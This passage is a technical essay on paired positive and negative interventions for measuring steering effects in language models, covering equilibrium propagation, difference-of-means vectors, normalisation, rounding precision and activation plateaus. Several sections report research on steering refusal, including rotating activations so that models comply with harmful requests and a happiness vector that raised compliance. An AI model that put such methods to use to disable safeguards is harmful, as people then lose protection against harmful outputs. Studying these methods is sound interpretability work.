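Averaging each pair cancels the odd part of g and keeps the even part, the reverse of what a central difference does. The odd part averages to zero over the whole distribution, so it would only add noise to the estimate.

For example, let g(Z) = Z + 0.1Z², where Z has a standard normal distribution. The mean of g over two independent draws has variance 0.51, while its mean over an opposite pair, Z and −Z, has variance 0.02. But if g were even, both members of the pair would give the same value, and the second evaluation would add no information.

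Simultaneous perturbation uses a random direction to estimate a gradient, which is the list of slopes along every coordinate. A central difference for each coordinate of a 3,584-entry activation would take 7,168 runs. James Spall's *Multivariate Stochastic Approximation Using a Simultaneous Perturbation Gradient Approximation* (1992) needs only two. The method draws a vector Δ whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random, evaluates the function at x + cΔ and x − cΔ, where c is the step size, and estimates the slope along coordinate i as

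[f(x + cΔ) − f(x − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ)

The subtraction removes the even terms from every pair, as in any central difference. However, the estimate for each coordinate also contains the slopes along the other coordinates with random signs, and these cancel only on average over many draws. If the true gradient is (3, 1), drawing Δ = (1, 1) gives an estimate of (4, 4) and drawing Δ = (1, −1) gives (2, −2). Neither is close to the true gradient, but their average is (3, 1).

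A one-sided difference with a random sign also relies on cancellation over many draws. Each estimate is approximately f′ + hf″/2 or f′ − hf″/2, with equal probability. The hf″/2 term cancels in the average but adds noise to each estimate. Researchers have directly compared this approach with a true opposite pair when training neural networks.

### A controlled test in neural networks

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, trains networks whose units influence each other in both directions and settle into a steady state. The network first settles freely on an input. Then the experimenter adds a small force that pulls the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. The strength of this force is the training nudge, β. A negative β pushes the output away from the correct answer.

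Scellier and Bengio proved that the gradient of the training loss equals, up to a sign, the derivative of a simple measurement with respect to β, taken at β = 0. For the weight between two units, the measurement is the product of their activities. The network can therefore learn from a finite difference in β, without a separate backward calculation:

| Estimate | States that the experimenter compares | Main error |
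|---|---|---|
| One-sided | β and 0 | order β |
| Random sign | β or −β, and 0 | order β, cancelling on average |
| Symmetric | β and −β | order β² |

Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, compared the one-sided, random-sign and symmetric estimates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the same architecture and squared-error loss throughout and ran each version five times. The one-sided estimate gave a test error of 86.64 per cent, little better than the 90 per cent expected from guessing. Random signs reduced the error to 21.55 per cent, and the symmetric estimate to 12.45 per cent. Backpropagation through time, which calculates the gradient by working backwards through the settling process, gave 11.10 per cent.

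One unstable run out of five raised the average error for random signs. The other four averaged 12.61 per cent, nearly as good as the symmetric estimate, and the averages imply an error of about 57 per cent for the unstable run. The symmetric estimate was more reliable in this experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points compared with 20 for random signs, but it required an extra settling phase.

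This advantage can be small. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. In a predictive coding network, each layer settles by reducing the mismatch between its state and a prediction from the layer before. The correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 14.02 per cent of test images with random signs, 13.23 per cent with symmetric nudging and 12.20 per cent with backpropagation. Random signs roughly halved the length of an experiment, because in this kind of network they require only one nudged state.

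The two studies used different networks, so they do not show why the gap shrank. Smaller nudges may be part of the reason. On a smaller network, Kerjan and colleagues found that any β between 0.0002 and 0.1 worked about equally well, as long as the network had enough steps to settle. They also found that on a reduced version of ImageNet, negative nudges alone worked about as well as symmetric nudging, while positive nudges alone did much worse. Positive and negative one-sided estimates have first-order errors of the same size and opposite signs, so the order of the error alone doesn't predict how well a network will train.

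### Incomplete settling and drift

Symmetric nudging can also remove an error unrelated to curvature. *Symmetric Equilibrium Propagation for Thermodynamic Diffusion Training* (De, 2026) simulated an analogue system with 64 variables on synthetic data and gave it limited time to settle. De compared each estimated gradient with the true one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite vectors. The one-sided estimate scored −0.73, so on average it would have pushed the weights the wrong way, while the symmetric estimate scored 0.77.

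De attributes the wrong direction to incomplete settling. If the system is still moving when the nudge begins, the nudge doesn't cause all of its later movement. The one-sided estimate includes the unrelated movement and divides it by the small number β. The same movement occurs under both nudges, so the symmetric estimate cancels most of it, just as reversing a current cancels a thermoelectric voltage. De's measurements support this explanation. The symmetric estimate's error grew as β², as the theory predicts, but the one-sided error grew as about β^0.4 instead of β, which suggests that something besides curvature dominated it.

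In *Lock-in EP*, Tammali and Olin-Ammentorp (2026) apply lock-in amplification, a measurement method from physics, to networks of oscillators. A lock-in amplifier varies a setting at a known frequency and picks out the part of the response at that frequency. In the simplest version, the nudge β switches repeatedly between a positive and a negative value. Multiplying the response by +1 or −1 to match the sign of β and then averaging gives the central difference. They replace the abrupt switching with a cosine wave to avoid exciting the network at higher frequencies. The averaging suppresses slow drift and fast noise, but β must vary much more slowly than the network settles. So far they have demonstrated the method only in simulations of shallow networks.

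### Equal nudges with unequal effects

Gower (2026), in *PotentialEP*, describes a case where equal and opposite nudges moved a network by unequal amounts. The method trains an image generator in which a spring of stiffness λ holds the image near a starting point. The training cost is quadratic, so the nudge acts as a second spring of stiffness β. A positive nudge makes the combined spring stiffer and a negative nudge makes it softer. The displacement is proportional to

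β / (λ + β)

If λ is 1, a nudge of 0.5 moves the image by 0.33 in these units, while a nudge of −0.5 moves it by −1, three times as far. The central difference of the displacement is 1.33, although the true slope at zero is 1. Subtraction removes the even part of the mismatch, but an error of order (β/λ)² remains. In an earlier application of the same training method, *FlowEqProp* (2026), a strongly curved cost also reduced the range of nudges that gave an accurate estimate.

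Gower solves this by calculating the slope of the cost once, at the free state, and applying it as a constant force. The displacement is then proportional to β, so the two nudges move the image by almost exactly opposite amounts. When Gower compared the resulting weight updates with those from backpropagation, the cosine similarity was at least 0.99 for nudges from 3 to 1,000 with the constant force, but only at a nudge of 1 with the quadratic cost.

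Rounding sets the lower limit of the range, and truncation sets the upper limit. At a nudge of 0.3, the similarity was only 0.77 in the low-precision arithmetic Gower used for training, but 1.0000 in double precision. Extra precision did not help when the nudges were too large. Gower then trained a generator in two phases, with a nudge of 30 in the first and a larger one in the second. The generator scored 3.64 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 3.54 for backpropagation. Each figure comes from a single training run.

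The unequal displacement is an error if the experimenter defines the intervention as the displacement, because the reversal is then imperfect. It is part of the network's response if the intervention is defined as the nudge. Adding αv or −αv to an activation avoids this ambiguity at the point of injection, because the two displacements there are equal and opposite apart from rounding.

Symmetric nudging cannot correct an estimate that converges to the wrong quantity. The original theory assumes that each pair of units influences each other equally. When Laborieux and colleagues gave the forward and backward connections separate weights, symmetric nudging with the older learning rule left a test error of 75.47 per cent. A rule that applied the same updates to both sets of weights reduced it to 13.15 per cent. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (2026) shows that the older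 rule gives the wrong gradient in such networks even with opposite nudges. Making β smaller would only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value. The paper removes the error by adding a correction to the forces during the nudged phase.

### Finite differences and automatic differentiation

For most researchers who study language models, automatic differentiation is a better way to find a slope. It applies the chain rule to every operation in a program. One backward pass gives the slope of the metric along every entry of an activation, usually with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. The method requires no step size and has no truncation error. If the weights are available, the metric is differentiable and the question concerns only the slope at the starting point, finite differences are unnecessary except as a check on the code. Related calculations, called Hessian-vector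 products, give information about curvature.

Finite differences remain useful when no backward pass is possible, as with an analogue device or a model that the experimenter can only query. They also measure something that a gradient does not, which is the effect of a change of a definite size. For a function without jumps, the central difference at dose α is exactly the average slope between −α and α:

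O(α) / α = (1 / 2α) ∫ y′(t) dt, from t = −α to t = α

This holds for large doses as well as small ones, and for functions with corners. In numerical analysis, truncation error is the difference between this average and the slope at the centre. An experimenter studying a steering vector at its working dose may care more about the average than the slope at the centre.

A rectified linear unit with an input of −1 has an output of zero, and its gradient is zero because small changes to the input don't change the output. A dose of 2 raises the output to 1, and a dose of −2 leaves it at zero. The odd and even parts are both 0.5. The central difference is 0.25, because the slope is 1 over a quarter of the range between the two doses and zero over the rest. A search that ranked units by gradient would miss this one, even though a dose of 2 switches it on.

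## Building the opposite intervention inside a network

When a function's input is a single number, a step has only one opposite. An activation has thousands of entries, so an experimenter must choose a direction and then one of several ways to form its opposite. These choices determine what reverses between the two runs and what stays the same.

### What a difference of means cancels

The refusal vector is a difference of means, the usual choice for finding a concept's direction. If μ₊ is the average activation over prompts that express the concept and μ₋ is the average over the contrasting prompts, then

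v = μ₊ − μ₋

Alternatives to the difference of means include training a classifier to separate the groups and running principal component analysis on the differences between matched prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews these methods and adopts the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported.

Suppose that s is everything the two groups share, c is the concept, and n₊ and n₋ are whatever else each group contains on average. Then

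μ₊ = s + c + n₊

μ₋ = s − c + n₋

v = 2c + (n₊ − n₋)

The shared part s cancels completely. Any other property cancels only if its average is the same in both groups.

The shared part can be large enough to hide the rest. The blog post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) averaged GPT-2 XL activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then listed the eight tokens closest to each average. The first seven were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtracting the model's overall mean activation, the fantasy list began with "Elven" and "warrior", and the science fiction list with "cosmic" and "interstellar". The sports list made sense only after subtracting the average of stories from many genres, which also removed what stories have in common. This evidence is anecdotal,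 as the post acknowledges.

Subtracting one concept from another can also produce a vector that changes both. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" increases love and decreases hate, which are separate changes unless the model represents the two as opposite ends of one line. A negative dose of this vector therefore removes love and adds hate, whereas a negative dose of "Love" minus the overall mean only removes love.

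### Contrasts that change one thing

The safest contrasts differ in a single word. For each concept, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a looser contrast for formality, pairing an instruction to draft a professional email with an instruction to text a friend. These prompts also differ in medium and audience, so the vector may contain all three differences.

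Any unwanted part of v changes sign along with the rest, so using both signs of the dose does not cancel its effect. That effect goes into the odd part of the response, just as a leakage current that reverses with an electric field can look like a dipole moment. The experimenter has to remove the unwanted part when building the contrast.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the prompts for age compare a young woman with an old man, the resulting vector changes gender as well. The paper's solution is to generate balanced pairs and to use only the tokens relevant to the concept. A more explicit version, proposed here, treats age and gender as two switches and averages the activations for all four combinations:

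age = (old woman + old man − young woman − young man) / 2

gender = (old man + young man − old woman − young woman) / 2

If age and gender add without interacting, gender cancels out of the age vector and age cancels out of the gender vector. Steering with the gender vector would then show how much a leftover gender difference could affect the metric.

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automatically constructs contrasts between related words. In each prompt, the model has to guess a word from a list of clues. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", the clues for "bank" might be "money, finance, teller, account" and those for "treasury" might be "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep both prompts on the same subject. Filters remove pairs in which a list gives away the answer or the two lists differ in length by more than two tokens, leaving about 130 of every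 500 pairs.

A separate language model scored how far each of a Llama model's completions had shifted towards the target word, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.66 for sentences that suggested the source word and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. Wang and colleagues used only positive doses. A negative dose should steer from "bank" to "treasury", so these contrasts would suit a paired test.

A vector built from matched prompts can still mix concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a vector for happiness made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The paper's method pairs each positive activation with the most similar negative one, takes the difference, and trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions. A vector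 meant to represent unsafe answers contained components related to refusal, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour.

### Checking the direction

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors from the same samples using seven prompt formats. The cosine similarity between the vectors ranged from 0.07 (nearly orthogonal) to 0.86. The vectors from all seven formats moved the logit difference in the intended direction on average, but for about a third of the samples, adding a positive multiple of the vector moved it in the opposite direction.

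Braun and colleagues found two measurements that predicted which datasets would produce effective steering vectors. The first was the cosine similarity between v and each pair's activation difference, which is low when v averages differences that point in several directions. The second was how cleanly the two groups' activations separated when projected onto the line through their means.

With 5 to 30 samples, the vector varied widely between random draws, but with 200 to 500 the cosine similarity between draws was above 0.99. Agreement between draws does not rule out a confound, because a difference in length that runs through the whole dataset would appear in every draw. Testing the vector in another format is a better check. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) extracts vectors from open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple-choice prompts, then steers with each on a separate task.

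The sign also needs checking, because adding a vector can suppress the concept it detects, as happens with the vectors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*.

The line through the two means also gives a scale for judging whether an altered activation is realistic. Braun and colleagues put the positive mean at 1 and the negative mean at −1, so v has length 2 on this scale. Adding v to the activation from a typical negative prompt moves it from −1 to 1, where positive examples lie, but subtracting v moves it to −3, which may be beyond anything real prompts produce. For a neutral prompt at 0, doses of 0.5 and −0.5 would give 1 and −1, both within the normal range along this line.

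### Four ways to form the opposite

| Pair | What reverses | What stays fixed | Does the reversed activation resemble a real one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract αv | The displacement along v | Everything at right angles to v | Possibly, if the dose is small and the prompt is near the middle |
| Patch with a + δ or a − δ | The displacement from the original to the donor | Whatever the two activations have in common | a + δ is real in a full patch, but a − δ usually is not |
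| Double or remove a feature | The feature's contribution | The other features | Zero is a common value, but perhaps not in that context |
| Rotate towards or away from v | The turn | The length, and everything outside the plane of rotation | Its length is normal, but its mix of features may not be |

### Adding and subtracting a vector

The displacements αv and −αv are exact opposites, but they usually change the length of the activation by different amounts. If v has length 1 and cosine c with an activation h of length r, then

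‖h ± αv‖² = r² ± 2αrc + α²

Suppose an activation h has length 10, the push along v has size 5, and the cosine between h and v is 0.2. The squared length is 100 + 20 + 25 = 145 after adding the push and 100 − 20 + 25 = 105 after subtracting it, so the lengths are 12.04 and 10.25. If v is at right angles to h, the middle term disappears and both lengths are 11.18, so the change in length is purely even, meaning it is the same for both signs.

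RMSNorm, the normalisation method in most current language models, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its length, and then multiplies each entry by a fixed learned weight. Dividing by the length changes every feature in the vector, including those unrelated to v:

| | No push | Push of +5 | Push of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before normalisation | 10 | 12.04 | 10.25 |
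| Cosine with v | 0.20 | 0.58 | −0.29 |
| Strength of a feature at right angles to v, after normalisation | 100% | 83% | 98% |

If the metric depended only on that unrelated feature, it would fall by 17 per cent with the positive push and 2 per cent with the negative one, so its odd part would be about −7 per cent. An experimenter might conclude that v controls the metric, when the unequal lengths are the only cause. The activation also turns by unequal angles, 24.0 degrees towards v and 28.6 degrees away from it. If v were at right angles to h, the feature would fall by 11 per cent in both runs and contribute nothing to the odd part.

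As with Gower's unequal nudges, whether this counts as an imperfect reversal depends on how the experimenter defines the intervention. If the aim is to change only how much of a concept is present, the length is a second variable that does not reverse exactly.

One remedy is to remove the part of v that lies along h before steering, though this is not yet a standard method. The two steered activations then have exactly the same length at that position. However, the steering direction now varies slightly from token to token, so the experimenter is no longer testing a single fixed vector.

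### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the roles of direction and length in seven models, with vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained simple classifiers to detect each concept. On one sentiment dataset, a classifier for a Llama model was 92.5 per cent accurate using the whole activation, 92.4 per cent using only its direction, and 53.4 per cent, close to chance, using only its length. The pattern was the same in the other models and datasets.

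An activation's length affected fluency even when its direction was fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation until its cosine with the concept vector was 0.7, then changed only its length. Making it 20 per cent longer than the original reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. Task scores varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

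The vector's length matters even in a network that normalises before every layer, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, not to the normalised copy. A longer vector makes those additions relatively smaller, so later layers change its direction less. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information once the concept takes up much of the vector.

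Restoring the original length made little difference to task scores or perplexity when the same αv was added to every token. How much length matters therefore seems to depend on the method and the size of the change. Gemma models need more care than Llama or Qwen models, because their activation lengths vary much more between prompts. At the layer tested, the standard deviation of the length was about 53 per cent of its mean in Gemma, compared with 6 to 9 per cent in the others.

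The main experiments do not compare opposite pushes, because all the target cosines were positive. In a further test that does, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the part of the activation perpendicular to the concept vector by equal angles in either direction, keeping the activation's length and its cosine with the concept vector fixed. Perplexity rose by roughly the same amount in both directions. This is a published example of a nearly even response inside language models, and it occurred even though the lengths matched.

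### Reflecting a patch

A reflected patch is the scaled patch from earlier with a dose of −1. If a is the original activation, a′ is the donor activation and δ = a′ − a, an ordinary patch gives a + δ and a reflected patch gives a − δ. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) also writes a patch as an added term and lets the experimenter restrict δ to part of the activation, such as the output of one attention head. Pairing the ordinary patch with the reflected one is only a proposal.

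The reflected activation, 2a − a′, exaggerates every difference between the original and the donor. It is also too long. If a and a′ have the same length r, then

‖a − δ‖² = r² + 2‖δ‖²

If the original and patched activations both have length 10 and the cosine between them is 0.8, their difference δ has length 6.3 and the reflected activation has length 13.4. Patching leaves the length unchanged but reflection increases it, so the two interventions do not have opposite effects on length.

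Lee (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a related problem in earlier experiments comparing how strongly different directions affect a model's output. The baseline directions involved subtracting the original activation, so part of their effect came from weakening that activation. Lee proposed a baseline that does not use the original activation. In a patch, δ also subtracts the original activation by design, so a + δ removes it and a − δ doubles it.

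Networks can also respond sooner to a movement towards a real activation than to one towards a random point. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved activations in an early layer of GPT-2 in up to 100 small steps, either towards another real activation or towards a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The sharpest change in the final layer came after 41 steps on average for real targets and 52 for random ones. A reflected patch moves directly away from a real activation, so it may need a larger step to produce the same change. If so, unequal responses to a + δ and a − δ might partly be due to how unusual a − δ is.

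### Removing a feature and doubling it

Suppose a feature contributes fd to an activation, where d is its direction and f its strength. Doubling the feature adds fd and removing it subtracts fd, so the two changes are equal and opposite.

In Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results, Jack Lindsey compared removing a feature with doubling it. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, he chose inputs on which the feature was active, multiplied its strength by 0 or 2, and measured the average increase in the model's loss, or prediction error. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, removing a feature affected performance significantly more than doubling it. Merely weakening a feature changed the output almost as much as removing it, which suggests that the effect was not proportional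 to the size of the change.

Suppose that removal raised the loss by 0.3 and doubling raised it by 0.1. Taking doubling as the positive direction, the odd part would be −0.1 and the even part 0.2. The even part is unsurprising because training has already adjusted the network to reduce the loss, so disturbing a useful feature in either direction will often raise it. Measures of distance from the original output have a similar problem, since they cannot fall below zero. A logit difference is a better metric for testing whether a feature pushes towards a particular answer.

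Anyone who removes a component also needs to state the baseline that replaces its output. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a small experiment on one layer of a Gemma model, compared two ways of removing an attention head. Setting the head's output to zero reduced a feature's strength by 57 per cent, while replacing the output with its average raised it by 7 per cent. The two removals also have different opposites. For an output a with mean μ, the opposite of setting it to zero is setting it to 2a, and the opposite of replacing it with its mean is setting it to 2a − μ.

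Researchers can also remove a direction d, scaled to length 1, from an activation h by subtracting (h·d)d. If h·d is negative, this moves the activation toward +d, so averaging over prompts where h·d has different signs would mix opposite interventions. Adding and subtracting a fixed vector avoids this, but removal may be more meaningful for a feature that is either present or absent.

### Rotating at constant length

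Rotation changes an activation's direction without changing its length. Let u be the direction of h, and w the direction at right angles to u that points towards v within the plane containing both. Rotating by φ towards or away from v gives

h(±φ) = r (cos φ u ± sin φ w)

Reversing the rotation reverses the change along w, but the part along u shrinks by the same amount in both runs. For an activation of length 10, rotating by 30 degrees in either direction moves it by 5 or −5 along w and reduces its part along u by 1.34. Keeping the length constant therefore does not keep everything apart from v the same, and the shared loss along u can contribute to the even part.

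In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotated activations within a plane to control refusal in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The plane contains a difference-of-means vector for refusal and a second direction that captures how this vector varies across layers. As they moved the target angle around a full circle in 10-degree steps, the models changed from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. The angles that produced refusal and compliance lay on opposite sides of the circle. Adding a vector can only turn an activation by less than 180 degrees, and removing a direction leaves the activation at 90 degrees to that direction.

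Vu and Nguyen rotated activations to a chosen angle regardless of their starting angle, so the displacement varied between tokens. Their main version rotated only activations that already pointed towards refusal. It did so before every attention module and perceptron, so each later rotation started from an activation that earlier rotations had changed. Their method therefore did not pair opposite changes around the unaltered activation. A paired version would rotate by φ and −φ from the original angle at a single point in the network, but this remains a proposal.

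Another option is to match the cosine with v instead of the angle. Aparin and Gaintseva derive the dose that moves an activation of length r from cosine c to a target cosine γ:

α = r [γ √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c]

In the earlier example, with a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.2, raising the cosine by 0.3 takes a dose of 3.66, while lowering it by 0.3 takes a dose of −2.98. Because equal changes in cosine require unequal displacements, the experimenter must decide whether cosine or displacement defines the intervention before calculating the odd and even parts.

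### The choices in order

| Choice | Check |
|---|---|
| 1. The prompt groups | Compare their length, format and wording, and balance any property that differs |
| 2. The direction | Measure how well the individual pairs agree with v, then test v in another format |
| 3. The starting prompts | See where they fall between the two group means, and where each dose would move them |
| 4. The type of reversal | Average the two altered activations. The result should equal the original, or cos φ times the original for a rotation |
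| 5. The treatment of length | Record the length in both runs, then repeat the test with v at right angles to the activation |
| 6. The place and the text | Use the same layer, positions and tokens in both runs, and confirm that a dose of zero reproduces the original metric |
| 7. The sign | Confirm that a small positive dose moves the metric in the expected direction |

The fourth check should use the activations the network receives, because low-precision arithmetic can round away part of a small push. The sixth matters most when the model generates more than one token, because the two runs may soon contain different words, and later activations then differ for reasons other than the sign of the dose. Measuring the metric at the first new token or feeding both runs the same fixed text avoids this.

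## Choosing the size of the intervention

If the opposite interventions are too small, rounding error hides the response. Larger ones may still leave the output almost unchanged, because trained networks resist small changes to their activations. If the interventions are too large, the output depends mostly on them instead of the prompt.

### Rounding in low-precision arithmetic

Most language models run in bfloat16, a number format with 8 significant binary digits. Float32 has 24. For numbers just above 1, rounding can be off by 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) in bfloat16 and by 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) in float32. The formula for the best central-difference step, h = (3ε/|f‴|)^(1/3), converts these errors into doses. If all the derivatives equal 1, that formula and the matching one for the second difference give:

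| Format | Rounding error ε | Best dose for the slope | Worst-case error | Best dose for the curvature | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 0.23 | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.072 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.11 | 0.0065 | 0.39 | 0.026 |
| float32 | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.0056 | 0.000016 | 0.041 | 0.00028 |

The best dose in bfloat16 is 40 times the best dose in float32. Real metrics often require a larger dose still, because rounding error grows with the size of the value being rounded. Suppose the logits for "Mary" and "John" are 15 and 12. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can shift each logit by up to 0.031 and their difference by up to 0.0625. The best dose for measuring the slope then rises to 0.57, not counting any error that builds up inside the network.

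Rounding can also remove the push itself. A steering vector of length 1, spread evenly over 3,584 entries, changes each entry by 0.017. At a dose of 0.1 the change is 0.0017, which bfloat16 rounds away in every entry larger than 0.5.

Rounding sometimes removes only one of the two pushes. Suppose an entry is exactly 1 and the experimenter adds or subtracts 0.003. The neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1.0078 and 0.9961, because the spacing halves below 1. The sum, 1.003, rounds back to 1, but the difference, 0.997, rounds to 0.9961. The positive push is lost and the negative push grows to 0.0039, so the two are no longer equal and opposite.

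### Measured rounding limits

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided difference to estimate how quickly the log-probability of every possible next token changes as a model's weights move in a chosen direction. The paper checks these estimates against automatic differentiation, using GPT2-Large in bfloat16. The estimates were inaccurate when the step was too small, because of rounding, or too large, because of truncation, but there was a usable range in between. The paper recommends finding this range on the exact model being studied, since it depends heavily on the model's size and numerical precision.

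Their main experiments used a step of 0.0001. This isn't comparable with the 0.23 in the table, because their step multiplies a gradient over all the model's weights, so the distance moved also depends on that gradient's length.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured a precision floor directly. They added small random vectors to the token embeddings (the inputs to the first layer) of a 1.5-billion-parameter model running in float16, then measured how far the activations moved in later layers. Below a certain size, shrinking the vectors further did not reduce the movement, because what remained came from rounding. The floor was about 0.0005, or 2⁻¹¹, which is the spacing of float16 numbers between 0.5 and 1, where most of the activation values lay.

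In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) chose the numerical precision based on the size of the effect. Sweeney trained models on two sources of data in opposite orders and measured the gap in their loss. The noise in each loss measurement was about 0.00002 in float32 and 0.0001 in bfloat16. One model had a gap of about 0.007, far above either noise level, so Sweeney stored it in bfloat16. Another had a gap of only about 0.0001, roughly equal to the bfloat16 noise, so Sweeney ran it entirely in float32. Even so, only 28 of its 90 trials had a gap above the threshold set in advance.

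Sweeney also used central differences to measure how the logits respond to a change in the weights. To check which tokens responded most in models stored in bfloat16, Sweeney formed the two perturbed sets of weights in float32. The same approach would suit activations. An experimenter would add and subtract αv in float32 and keep the later layers in float32 too, because converting the result back to bfloat16 would reintroduce the rounding.

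The experimenter can estimate ε for a metric by computing the metric on a few dozen unaltered prompts in both the working precision and float32, then taking the largest difference. The three runs at −α, 0 and α should use the same batch size, because the way inputs are batched can change the rounding.

### Activation plateaus

Higher precision does not help if the network barely responds. An activation plateau is a region around an activation in which small changes hardly alter the output. In *Interim research report: Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described plateaus in GPT-2 and reported that moving towards another real activation affected the output more than moving in a random direction. One of the two researchers later became less confident in that comparison because of the baseline problem that Lee found.

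In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied the same effect in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced one prompt's activations after the first layer with a blend of its own and another prompt's, and moved the blend from the first prompt to the second in 50 steps. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". The output stayed nearly constant except for a jump near the middle. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to the blend.

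Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly, so training creates the plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. A later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using rotations instead of blends.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) report in *Activation plateaus* that plateaus become more pronounced when more layers separate the push from the measurement. Plateaus may also depend on starting from a real activation, because Giglemiani and colleagues found none around artificial activations they built from sparse-autoencoder features.

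### Sensitivity to particular directions

Networks probably represent more features than their activations have dimensions. If so, the features' directions must overlap, and each active feature interferes slightly with the others. The network then has to suppress this interference while still responding to features that are active. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the shape of the plateaus fits this theory.

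They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. For each direction they took the median over 30 short prompts. They treated the plateau as broken when the response passed a threshold, which they set at half the largest response that both directions in a pair could produce. Then they mixed the two directions in different proportions and fitted the equation

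(x₁/r₁)ᵖ + (x₂/r₂)ᵖ = 1

Here r₁ and r₂ are the sizes of the smallest pushes that break the plateau along each direction alone, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each direction in a mixture that just breaks it. If p is 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as either direction alone, after adjusting for the network's different sensitivity to each. If p is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push, so the network is especially sensitive to the original directions.

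The candidate features included 33 differences of means for concepts such as gender, wealth, French and Python, which gave 318 pairs with little overlap. The strictest baseline used the same calculation on randomly matched prompts that shared no concept. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
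| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions optimised to change later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between randomly matched prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The result for differences of means held in five other models and when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layer, the threshold or the measure of response. It weakened, as expected, when they rotated the concept directions towards random ones, with p falling from about 2.4 to 2.0.

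The effect is small in practice. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either alone. For p = 2.42, the push is only 6 per cent larger. The true effect may be stronger, because a difference of means only approximates the feature the network uses. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones.

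These measurements support the claim that networks treat some directions specially. They are weaker evidence for error correction, since plateaus might also come from general robustness learned in training, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge.

The study also cannot separate odd from even responses. It pushed along each direction with only one sign, and it measured the response as a distance, which would make a purely odd effect look even.

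### How a plateau hides an effect

On a plateau, y(α) and y(−α) are both close to y(0), so the odd and even parts are both close to zero. Consider a made-up response with a boundary on each side:

y(α) = 4 / (1 + e^(−5(α − 2))) − 2 / (1 + e^(5(α + 3)))

The metric rises by 4 around a dose of 2 and falls by 2 around a dose of −3.

| Dose α | Response to +α | Response to −α | Odd part | Even part | Central difference |
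|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.97 | −1.00 | 2.49 | 1.49 | 0.83 |
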